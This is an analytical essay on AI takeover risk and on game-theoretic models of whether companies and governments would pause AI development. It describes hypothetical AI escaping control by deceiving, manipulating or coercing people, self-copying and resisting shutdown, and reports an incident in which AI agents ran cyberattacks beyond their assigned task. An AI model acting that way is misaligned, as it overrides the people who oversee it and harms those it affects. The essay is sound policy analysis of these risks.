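# Who would pause AI? Shared interest in avoiding an AI takeover, and actors who seek power

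## AI takeover, a pause and the games used to describe a race

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against the will of humans, including the systems' developers. Discussion of it mostly concerns artificial superintelligence, which does not exist yet. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all economically relevant fields. Such a system might escape human control by deceiving, manipulating or coercing people, or by copying and improving itself until people can no longer intervene.

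Some researchers and company heads want AI development to slow down or stop for a time because of the risk of an AI takeover. Others answer that anyone who stops while a rival carries on would be at too great a disadvantage. Who is right depends partly on what each company and government would gain or lose from a pause. Both sides have borrowed their terms from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic decisions.

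### Takeover, power grabs, misuse and accidents

In a human power grab, unlike an AI takeover, a person or small group uses AI that obeys them to take control over other people. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, names the two dangers separately: humans losing control of AI systems, and one person or company holding too much power. The distinction affects who would want a pause, because a takeover would take power from the AI's builders along with everyone else, while a power grab would benefit whoever carried it out.

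Misuse of AI means using a system to do deliberate harm, for instance to break into computers or make a biological weapon. Most misuse is not an attempt to rule people. Semafor's summary of an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes the same distinction, listing separately AI itself seizing power, autocratic states using AI for repression, and individuals creating bioweapons. In an ordinary accident, nobody intends harm. A system might give wrong medical advice or delete a company's files, and people notice, switch it off and repair what they can.

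Some incidents lie between an accident and a takeover. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes an episode involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which AI agents carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task. The agents escaped control only temporarily and over a limited area. Such an event would be a takeover if humans could not regain control.

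Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, and also the research toward that goal. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the chance of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong, while misuse depends on safeguards and testing. Better alignment lowers the risk of an AI takeover, but does not by itself lower the risk of a power grab. It may even raise that risk, since a would-be ruler needs AI that follows orders reliably.

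### What people mean by a pause

A pause is a halt to building more capable AI. One actor can pause alone, or several can pause together under an agreement, and some proposals combine the two. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, calls for AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to buy time and partly to convince China that the United States is serious. Negotiations on an international slowdown would follow. If they failed and China seemed set on racing, development would resume, as slowly as possible without losing to China. A joint pause, unlike a pause by one actor, raises the problem of verification, which means checking that the others keep to the agreement, for instance by inspecting data centres.

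Pacing is a milder option that slows capability progress, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei favours pacing but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his proposals is a waiting period before a new model may help to build its successor. The ChinaTalk newsletter's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes pacing as restricting what goes into development, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate AI research. A company that keeps building at full speed but waits longer before releasing its models to the public is not pacing, because its capabilities grow as fast as before.

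Proposals also differ in how a halt would end. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed it. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. That ban has no end date and might never be lifted, though it would not cover weaker AI. Giving up six months of progress is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up superintelligence indefinitely. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

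### Who is racing, and how far apart they are

Few organisations can build frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. In the United States they are mainly Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini), with Meta close behind. Their main Chinese rivals include Moonshot AI (Kimi), DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. The US and Chinese governments are also actors because they can regulate these companies, and the US government controls which advanced chips Chinese firms may obtain.

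The lead among US companies is small and changes hands often. On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that combines nine tests into one index, gave Claude Opus 5.5 58 points, GPT-6 Astra 57, Gemini 4 Argon 50 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 46. In November, Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 had 65, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 60 and GPT-6 Astra still 57, according to *Anthropic представила Claude Fable 5.2 и Mythos 5.2* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) counts new flagships from all three companies within ten days. The order also depends on the measure. Google took the top three places in the last week of November on Arena, a website where users vote blind on models' answers, according to ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), although such votes measure taste more than ability. Freedom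 Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei's essay describes leading US companies as rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

Other estimates of the Chinese lag mostly fall near the lower end of that range. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. ChinaTalk adds about two months to that average because US companies often use their best models in-house before releasing them. It also estimates that the lag would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not learn from US models and methods; the top US companies have roughly 16 times as much computing power. The UK government's AI Security Institute puts leading Chinese models four to seven months behind, as NDTV reports, and the US standards institute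 NIST put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April, according to Inc. Russia (2026). Tom's Hardware says in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that tighter chip controls and obstacles to copying US models could widen the gap to nine months.

Bloomberg Intelligence, by contrast, found the best Chinese model only 3% behind on the LiveBench tests in early October, as The Business Times reported in *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). But a gap in scores doesn't show how many months behind a model is, and its size depends on the choice of tests. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in October, the gap between the top model and the best open-weights model went from 3 points to 12. Chinese companies lead in open-weights models, which can be downloaded. A lag of six to nine months fits most of the evidence.

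That figure limits how long the United States could slow down alone. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Amodei as saying that if democracies slow by more than their lead, Chinese projects that do not slow will pull ahead. Qian doubts that any measured lead will settle the matter. Nobody Qian asked on a visit to Washington had a clear idea of how large a lead would be enough.

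### Three games

Game theory describes a situation by its actors, the choices open to each, and each actor's payoff for every combination of choices. A payoff is a number that measures how much an actor likes an outcome, all things considered. A best response is the choice that gives an actor its highest payoff, given what the others do. In an equilibrium, each actor is making its best response, so no actor can gain by changing its choice alone. Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends who have different favourite coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, even though one friend would prefer the other shop.

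In the tables below, A chooses the row and B the column. A's payoff comes first, and a higher number is better for the actor concerned. A prisoner's dilemma looks like this:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by pausing and 2 by racing. Racing is therefore A's best response either way, and the same holds for B, so both race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both paused. Trust does not help, because an actor certain that its rival will pause still does better by racing. An agreement here needs enforcement. If racing brought a sure penalty of 2, A would get 2 instead of 4 by racing against a pausing rival, and pausing would be better for A whatever B did. Inspectors would have to catch more than half of all cheats, because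 at half the expected penalty would be 1, which only cancels the gain from cheating.

The stag hunt is named after hunters who can each catch a hare alone but must work together to bring down a stag. Its payoffs differ from those of the prisoner's dilemma only in that each side gains more from a joint pause than from racing ahead of a rival that has paused.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
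| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

An actor might rank the outcomes this way if it believed that whoever wins the race could well lose control of its AI. An actor's threshold risk is the takeover risk above which it prefers pausing to racing when its rival pauses. This threshold depends on how bad the actor thinks a takeover would be compared with how good winning would be.

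In a stag hunt, both sides pausing is an equilibrium, and so is both sides racing. A cautious actor, one that would pause if it were sure its rivals would, needs assurance more than a threat of punishment. With these numbers, A does better by pausing if it thinks B is more likely than not to pause. The worse it is to be left behind, the more confident A has to be. If A's payoff from pausing alone were −2 instead of 1, it would have to be more than 80% sure that B would pause. Verification can give both sides the confidence they need, and then neither wants to break the deal.

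Deadlock is harder to negotiate away:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

Racing is again the best response to anything the rival does, but now both sides also prefer a joint race to a joint pause. An actor could have these preferences because it thinks a takeover is unlikely and expects large benefits from AI. A power-seeking actor could have them even if it takes the danger seriously, because it values control over others enough to accept a higher takeover risk. Even perfect inspections would not bring about a pause by themselves, since neither side wants one. The payoffs would have to change first. If a side payment, such as a share in the profits from existing AI, raised the value of a joint pause from 2 to 3.5, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and enforcement could then make a joint pause hold. If the value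 rose above 4, the game would become a stag hunt. Evidence that a takeover is more likely than the actor had thought could have a similar effect by lowering the value of racing.

Two-by-two tables leave out a lot. Roussel and colleagues, who also model two players with two choices, note that there could be more players, that a player could take a middle course by continuing with more attention to safety, and that moves could follow one another over time. They add that a country is not a single decision-maker, so a governing party that wants to win the next election may not choose what would serve the country in the long run.

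A race in progress is little evidence of which table applies, because both sides racing is an equilibrium in all three. Warnings against pausing alone don't settle the question either. The American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank that Roussel and colleagues quote, objects that a one-sided moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. A government in a stag hunt could make the same objection, since pausing alone is its worst outcome too. To tell the games apart, we need to know whether an actor would race even if it were certain that its rival had paused and, if so, whether it would still prefer both pausing to both racing. Actors may differ on this. In one situation that Roussel and colleagues model, the leader pauses for fear of catastrophe while the laggard keeps racing because it sees a small chance to overtake. Which of these games are the companies and the two governments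 in, and are they all in the same one?

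## Why avoiding AI takeover looks like an interest everyone shares

A common answer is that they are all in a stag hunt, because an AI takeover would ruin every one of them. If so, the main obstacles to a pause are ignorance and distrust, and information and inspections can reduce both. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China and the United States both have a vital interest in averting a race to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion from assumptions that supporters of a race usually make. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, written for the research group AI Impacts, starts from what individuals have to lose. Put together, the argument runs like this:

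1. An AI takeover would harm whoever built the AI as much as anyone else.
2. The companies and governments that could build such an AI can see the danger.
3. More time and more alignment research would reduce it.
4. So each of them prefers a joint pause to a joint race.
5. So they will agree on a pause and keep to it.

These writers don't go as far as the last step. Katzke and Futerman call cooperation achievable, and Grace mainly wants people to stop dismissing the idea.

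### What the builder stands to lose

Americans who want their country to race for superintelligence often assume that it would bring a decisive military advantage, meaning the ability to defeat any state without superintelligence, including nuclear powers. Katzke and Futerman accept this assumption but argue that it is a reason not to race. An AI that could defeat China's armed forces could defeat America's too if it got out of control. Losing control would also be more likely if the assumption is right, because a decisive advantage would require a very fast jump in capability. If AI improved gradually, rivals would keep pace, or would see the advantage coming and intervene. During a fast jump, researchers would have little time to replace control methods that had worked on weaker systems.

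The AI would have no particular reason to spare its makers. Rendall and colleagues point out that it could harm people without being hostile to anyone, just by using up resources they need. It would also resist attempts to switch it off, because being switched off would stop it from reaching almost any goal.

Still, even if a takeover would harm the builder as much as any other person, most of the harm would fall on other people. Suppose a company's founder would accept a 10% chance of his own death in return for enormous wealth and a place in history. If he goes ahead, he exposes eight billion other people to the same risk, and most of them get much less in return. The founder and everyone else want to avoid a takeover, but they can disagree about how much risk is worth taking.

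Climate change is a worse version of the same problem. A country that burns coal gets cheap electricity, while other countries suffer most of the harm from the warming it causes, so it may do better by burning coal even if every other country stops. A takeover would leave even the AI's builder with nothing, but until then the builder earns the profits while everyone shares the risk.

Dasdan (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion from the comparison in *The Tragedy of Productivity*. He argues that racing is each actor's best choice whatever the others do, and his index rates AI as orders of magnitude harder to coordinate on than climate change or nuclear weapons. One of his cases is the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite international talks on weapons. The paper is preliminary and was written with AI assistance, and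 the drone case doesn't support his conclusion very well, because a drone poses little danger to the army that launches it. If superintelligence endangers its owner, racing may no longer be the best response to a rival that has stopped.

Somebody wants a human power grab to happen, unlike climate change or an AI takeover. Katzke and Futerman count it among the dangers of a race, because the few people who controlled a state's superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, which would make a coup far more likely. Most citizens would see this as a reason not to race, but those who expected to be in control could see it as a reason to hurry.

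### Whether they see the danger, and whether time helps

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). Grace wrote in 2022 that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys already gave AI a 5–10% chance of destroying humanity. She guessed that convincing the ten most relevant company leaders would be enough for a decent slowdown.

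Rendall and colleagues say that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned, and that policymakers with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Katzke and Futerman partly answer this by arguing that a state unaware of what superintelligence could do has no motive to race for it. But a company can build ever more capable AI for profit, and a government can encourage it for economic growth, without either thinking about superintelligence. Even people who agree that there is a danger may differ widely about its size.

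A year's delay seems useful because it gives researchers another year for alignment work. Grace adds that politics and public opinion can also change a good deal in a year, as opinion did in February 2020. The main dispute is over when to pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* recalls an argument from 2023 for waiting until AI is good enough to help with alignment research, when even six months might achieve a lot. Pausing too early could also use up the world's patience, and if chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might advance suddenly when it ended. These reasons mostly favour a late pause, but that is also when a leader has the most to lose by stopping, because it is closest to the prize.

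### From wanting a joint pause to getting one

Even if every actor prefers a joint pause to a joint race, they would still race in a prisoner's dilemma. For a joint pause to hold, each must also prefer to pause when its rival pauses.

Katzke and Futerman argue that states do have this preference. They call the resulting game a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. In one of their examples, the US government is about to develop superintelligence and puts the chance of losing control at 10%. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will go ahead, and it considers Chinese military dominance as bad as a takeover. So it builds, because 10% is less than 20%. If it were certain that China would hold back, it would wait, because waiting would then avoid the 10% risk without adding another.

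In Katzke and Futerman's sample payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both build. If only one builds, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (These numbers fit their text only if the column player's number comes first.) A state then does better by holding back as long as it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too, so inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. The threshold is this low only because joint restraint is worth so much more than any other outcome, and that assumes states want above all to survive and place no value on dominance itself. Katzke and Futerman take this assumption from supporters of a race, who say that America must win to protect itself, but it doesn't hold for an actor that seeks power.

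Grace does put a value on winning. She begins with an arms race in which building weapons costs 1 and a side that builds alone takes everything the other owns, worth 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If building instead destroyed everything for certain, nobody would do it, whatever the rival did. Grace compares this with eating sand, which the whole world avoids without a treaty because hardly anyone has a reason to do it. Few people think that AI is as dangerous as that, so she also considers a 50% chance of destruction, with the winner taking all if the world survives:

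| | B holds off | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds off** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **A builds** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

If A builds alone, it loses 1 for certain and has equal chances of losing another 10 or gaining 10. That averages −1, which is worse than the 0 it gets if both hold off. But if B builds, A gets −6 by building and −10 by holding off. This is a stag hunt, and with the same gains and losses it remains one for any chance of destruction between 45% and 90%. Below 45%, A does better by building even if B holds off, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. Above 90%, A does better by holding off even if B builds. Grace stresses that she made up the numbers, and that with the real ones the world could be in any of these games.

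As evidence that people hold back from useful technologies, Grace mentions that the US drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with very different cultures have also mostly avoided cloning people or altering their genes, without any explicit agreement. These cases show that people can resist economic pressure for decades. They are weaker evidence that people would hold back in a race, since a country that cloned people would gain little for a generation, while the lead in AI can change within months.

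In April 2026, Grace asked why the people in charge of AI didn't simply talk to one another. *An easy coordination problem?* (Grace, 2026) names four heads of AI companies who have called AI a huge risk to humanity: Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei. Grace questions whether, if they decided together to pause, they would really be unable to win over the other people they needed or work out how to police the deal. She accepts that they would need China's leader, Xi Jinping, but asks what would stop them from contacting him and offering him something he wants.

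Part of the answer is that these men control less than their titles suggest. Most of them depend on investors or a parent company, who could cut off the money or replace them if they stopped. Each would also have to trust competitors with his company's future. Her question is still fair, because people overcome such difficulties in other negotiations. But it assumes that all five want the deal. Someone who privately thinks the risk is small, or who badly wants to win, can praise the idea of a joint pause while making sure it never happens.

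### Sharing research and giving up a lead

The claim that everyone has an interest in preventing a takeover often covers both alignment research and slowing down, but the research is much easier to agree on.

An alignment finding is close to what economists call a public good, something many people can use at once and its producer cannot easily keep from others. If Anthropic publishes a way to detect deception in a model, OpenAI and DeepSeek can use it too, and it still works just as well for Anthropic. But everyone would rather let someone else pay for a public good. Suppose a research project costs $10 million and reduces the takeover risk by an amount worth $6 million to each of two companies. Together they would gain $12 million, but neither will pay for it alone. If they split the bill, the project can go ahead and neither falls behind the other.

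Working on safety can make sense even when a rival does none. Grace built a spreadsheet model in which two players divide their effort between safety and capabilities, and part of each player's safety work also helps the other. In one scenario, unaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future, and the rival puts all its effort into winning. A player who puts everything into safety cuts its own chance of winning from 50% to zero. That is still its best choice, because half of its safety work carries over to the rival, and a half-safe victory for the rival is better than an unsafe victory of its own. This result holds only if the rival uses the research and the player doesn't care very much who wins. In this scenario, the rival would make nearly as good use of a safe AI as the player would.

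Slowing down differs from alignment research because an actor that slows down loses ground if its rivals carry on. Alignment findings also add up no matter who produces them, whereas a single holdout can defeat a pause. Rendall and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone.

Progress on alignment can even make a pause harder to keep. In Grace's game with a 50% chance of destruction, building while the rival holds off is worth −1, and each actor gets 0 if both hold off, so two actors who trust each other will both hold off. If shared research cuts the chance to 40%, building alone becomes worth +1, and the stag hunt turns into a prisoner's dilemma. Actors who were going to race anyway are better off, since each now gets −5 instead of −6. But two who would have held off may now race and get −5 each instead of 0. So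 rivals could agree on the value of alignment research and still find a pause no easier to keep, or even harder.

In their July 2026 statement, the employees say that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI development, and they want an international effort to create the tools for pacing it. The blogger thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they are asking for preparations, not for a change of pace now.

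Rendall and colleagues think that joint American and Chinese research on AI safety might succeed even if attempts to limit development fail, and that it would make the first builder of superintelligence more likely to know how to align it. That seems right, but they also expect a race to encourage secrecy and reward those who skip safety work, so the winner could have a good alignment method and not take the time to use it.

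### People who would welcome AI successors

The interest in avoiding a takeover is not quite universal, because some people would not count one as a loss. In testimony to the Canadian parliament published by openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger named several motives for racing, including money and the belief that someone else will build the AI anyway. He said that some people in the industry also want AI to replace humanity as the natural next step in evolution, and that many have said so publicly. Grace allows for such people when she writes that, even with good information, there would still be people with "unusual values" to deal with.

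Even these people might not like the successors they got. Someone who hopes that AI will be wiser or happier than humans needs an AI with particular goals, and Rendall and colleagues warn that a poorly aligned one could pursue goals that no human desires. So people who hope for good successors also have a reason to want more alignment research and more time for it. Rendall and colleagues add that a superintelligence might not adopt the right values by itself, because philosophers dispute whether all sufficiently intelligent beings would reach the same moral views, and because an AI might recognise the right values without acting on them.

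That leaves people who would accept any successor, whatever its values. There are probably few of them, but one in charge of a leading company could do great damage. Persuasion won't help much with such people, but Krueger's proposal doesn't rely on it. He wants to deny everyone the huge quantities of chips and energy that the race requires.

### People who would lose by waiting

Many more people could lose by a pause because they would die before it ended. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them, including old age. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, which is how long people would live on average if they kept the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds.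 If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching at once increases life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

These figures compare launching now with never launching, so they have little bearing on a pause of a few years. When Bostrom lets the launch date vary, he often finds that some delay is best, usually less than ten years unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. In many of his scenarios, developers should move quickly until they have a system ready to launch, then pause for months or a few years while they study it. He therefore accepts some pauses, though he would oppose the indefinite bans that some campaigners want.

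How long a person should be willing to wait depends heavily on age and health. On Bostrom's assumptions, the average person has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying in any one year. A year's pause is then worth it for that person if it cuts the takeover risk from 10% to 7.5%, but not if it cuts the risk only to 8%. Someone with five years left has about an 18% chance of dying during that year, and would be worse off with the pause even if it removed the takeover risk entirely. Bostrom accepts that people who are old, sick or poor should, other things being equal, prefer an earlier launch. This may affect whether leaders choose to pause, since Donald Trump is 80 and Xi Jinping is 73. A leader who cared only about his own survival, and who expected superintelligence to extend it, would be less willing to wait than most of the people he governs.

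But few people care only about their own survival. An old person may accept a delay for the sake of grandchildren, although Bostrom thinks young people's concern for their parents and grandparents roughly cancels this out. He also notes that a medical breakthrough without superintelligence would make longer delays worthwhile, and Grace considers it plausible that narrower AI could do a lot for medicine and longevity. The mathematician Haggstrom, who is 58, finds Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

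The largest omission in Bostrom's analysis is everyone not yet born. In his preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he writes that he had planned a second analysis aimed at minimising the risk of extinction, but left it out for length. It might have reached a similar conclusion to his 2003 work, which showed that, if future generations count, even very long delays can in theory be worth it for a lower risk of extinction.

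## How high the risk must be before pausing serves a racer's own interest

Hardly anyone would accept a guaranteed AI takeover in return for winning the race, but many people would accept a small chance of one. In Grace's hypothetical example, the highest risk worth accepting was 45%. A short formula gives this limit for other gains and losses.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose an actor counts a joint pause as 0, so that every other outcome is a gain or a loss compared with pausing. Winning the race with an AI that stays under control is worth W, and a takeover is worth −D. The takeover risk is q. If the actor races while its rival pauses, it wins safely with probability 1 − q and suffers a takeover with probability q. On average, racing then pays

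(1 − q)W − qD.

Pausing is better if this is less than 0, which means that W < q(W + D). Dividing both sides by W + D gives the threshold risk:

q* = W / (W + D).

If a takeover would be as bad as winning would be good (D = W), the threshold is 50%. It falls to 10% if a takeover would be nine times as bad, and to 1% if it would be 99 times as bad. Grace's limit was 45% instead of 50% because building also lowered her players' payoffs by 1. An actor with an unusually large W, such as one that values having power over others, has a higher threshold.

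Nobody can look up the ratio of D to W. Saying that a takeover would be nine times as bad as winning would be good just means that you would be equally happy with a pause or with a gamble that has a 90% chance of winning and a 10% chance of a takeover. So an actor can't use the formula to work out how much risk to accept. The formula does explain how two governments can agree on the risk and still choose differently. If both put the risk at 5%, a government with D = 9W would race against a paused rival, and one with D = 99W would not.

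The formula does not include how bad it would be to lose the race, because an actor whose rival is certain to pause will not lose, whether it races or not. The usual argument for racing, that a rival's victory would be terrible, therefore gives no reason to race against a rival that has stopped.

The payoff from losing, −L, matters when the rival might not pause. If both race and each is equally likely to win, each gets (1 − q)(W − L)/2 − qD on average. An actor that pauses while its rival races gets −(1 − q)L − qD. Racing is better by (1 − q)(W + L)/2, which is positive unless a takeover is certain. So above the threshold risk the game is a stag hunt, where each side does better to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. L affects how sure each side must be that the other will pause before it is willing to pause too.

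If W = 10, L = 10 and D = 90, the threshold is 10%. At a takeover risk of 20%, an actor should pause if it thinks its rival is more than 44% likely to pause. If losing were three times as bad (L = 30), the actor would have to be about 62% sure that its rival would pause. With L = 10 but a risk of only 11%, it would have to be 90% sure. An agreement between actors for whom the risk is barely over the threshold would therefore need very good verification.

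Below the threshold, the game is usually a prisoner's dilemma. It can also be a deadlock if the risk is very low and the gain from winning is larger than the loss from losing. With W = 10, L = 2 and D = 90, both sides prefer a joint race to a joint pause when the risk is under about 4%.

### What the formula assumes

The derivation assumes that a lone racer is certain to win. If it might fail, and nobody else built anything, the threshold would not change, because the racer's possible gain and possible loss would shrink by the same proportion. But if the rival noticed the cheating and caught up at once, the cheater would only have started a joint race, which is worse for it than a joint pause except in a deadlock.

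A racer whose rival has paused also has time to be careful, since it could spend months on testing and still come first. The relevant q is its risk under those conditions, which could be much lower than the risk in a close race. Two actors with a threshold of 10% might agree that a joint race carries a 20% risk, but each might still be tempted to cheat on a pause if it thought it could build the AI alone at a 5% risk.

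The derivation also assumes that only the winner's AI matters, because an obedient superintelligence would stop any later AI from taking over. Suppose instead that both racers finish their AIs and that each AI has an independent 20% chance of taking over. The risk of a takeover is then 36% if both race. With W = L = 10 and D = 90, an actor whose rival is racing gets −26 by pausing and about −32 by racing, so it should pause even though its rival won't. With these payoffs, the same is true whenever the risk from each AI is above about 11%. Full independence is an extreme assumption, since an obedient superintelligence would probably give some protection. Still, "they will build it anyway" is a weaker reason to join a race if a second AI adds to the danger.

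### When a pause still ends with a winner

Roussel and colleagues instead fix the risk of racing at 15% and ask how bad a catastrophe would have to be before two countries would pause. They base the 15% on surveys. In one survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale, and in an earlier one, respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. These figures concern AI development in general, not a race compared with a pause, so 15% is more an illustration than an estimate. Better data may not be available for a long time. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language essay about the same model from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, points out that the builders of the atomic bomb could work out that it would not ignite the atmosphere, whereas controlling superintelligence is still an open scientific problem.

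In the model, winning safely is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −C to both countries. The winner's advantage, A, is how much better off the first country to build superhuman AI is than the second. (Roussel and colleagues call it W, but W already has another meaning here.) A country whose rival wins safely gets 1 − A, so if A = 1, the loser gets 0. The other two variables are the capability gap between the countries and σ, which Roussel and colleagues call technological uncertainty. When σ is small, the country that is ahead, or that cuts corners, is very likely to win.

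Unlike most proposals for a pause, their moratorium still ends with a winner. If both countries pause, one of them goes on to build superintelligence, but with enough precautions to remove all the risk. Two equal rivals that both pause therefore each keep a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to 82% when σ is 0.1, or 68% when σ is 0.2.

Let r be the chance that a country's rival wins when both do the same, and let b = 0.15/σ. A country does better by pausing alongside a rival that pauses if

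C ≥ (A/0.15)(1 − e^(−b))r − 1,

where e is about 2.718. It does better by pausing even against a rival that races if

C ≥ (0.85A/0.15)(e^b − 1)r − 1.

For equal rivals, r = 0.5. If A = 1 and σ = 0.1, the two limits are 1.59 and 8.86. The table gives these and two other cases:

| Winner's advantage (A) | Uncertainty (σ) | Only a joint race is stable | Both are stable | Only a joint pause is stable |
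|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 2.2 | C above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 5.9 | C above 5.9 |

Roussel and colleagues call the situation "preemption" if only a joint race is stable, "trust" if a joint race and a joint pause are both stable, and "safe harmony" if only a joint pause is stable. Trust is a stag hunt. Safe harmony is possible because a country that pauses can still win, and would do so safely, so pausing reduces the risk even if the other country races.

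The fourth situation, "subversion", arises only when the rivals are unequal. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both raced or both paused, with A = 1 and σ = 0.1. If C is above about 1, the leader will pause whatever the laggard does, because it would still beat a racing laggard two times in three. If C is below about 3.7, the laggard will race against a paused leader, because racing raises its chance of winning from 10% to 33%. When C is between these values, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The model cannot show whether the United States and China are in this position, because it has no scale for converting a lead of six to nine months into a capability gap.

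A catastrophe 1.6 times as bad as winning is good seems a low bar for equal rivals. With a 15% risk, the formula for q* gives a much higher bar of 5.7. Most of the difference comes from assuming that a joint pause leaves each country a 50% chance of winning, which reduces the gain from cheating and lowers the bar from 5.7 to 2.3. The bar falls further, to 1.6, because the cheat wins only 82% of the time. A country asked to give up superintelligence indefinitely would not have that 50% chance, so the higher bar is the relevant one. The Future of Life Institute, which two of the seven authors list as an affiliation, campaigns for this kind of ban.

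The result also depends on a pause removing all the risk. If a pause left a 5% risk and reduced speed just as much, the lower limit for equal rivals would rise from 1.6 to about 2.7. In Roussel and colleagues' model, one country always wins, and a higher σ favours a pause because it makes cutting corners less useful. They present σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible and conclude that such doubt favours a pause, but doubt about whether anyone can succeed might not make cutting corners less useful.

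The Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven does not claim that real countries have reached these limits. It takes current investment and rhetoric as signs that the major powers still expect to gain more from racing than they risk.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) derive a simpler condition. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. In their model, two countries each develop AGI at a baseline or accelerated pace, and one always gets there first. If only one accelerates, the other still has a chance x, below 50%, of coming first. Acceleration by either country does harm c to both, which includes harm from misuse and war as well as loss of control.

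By accelerating alone, a country raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. If A is the difference between coming first and coming second, it gains (0.5 − x)A and pays c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)A > c,

and a stag hunt if c is larger. For instance, if x = 0.2 and A = 10, accelerating alone brings a gain of 3. If a takeover would cost 90, an extra takeover risk of 3.3% is enough to cancel that gain. As in Roussel and colleagues' model, the threshold is low partly because a careful country still has a good chance of winning.

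In Abraham and colleagues' model, though, a country never does better by holding back once its rival accelerates. The shared loss arises as soon as either country speeds up, even if the careful one wins the race, so holding back no longer prevents it. Whether harmony is possible therefore depends on whether a careful winner can keep the world safe from a reckless loser, which can't be determined from either model. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, and acknowledge that the game changes otherwise.

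### Safety and speed as matters of degree

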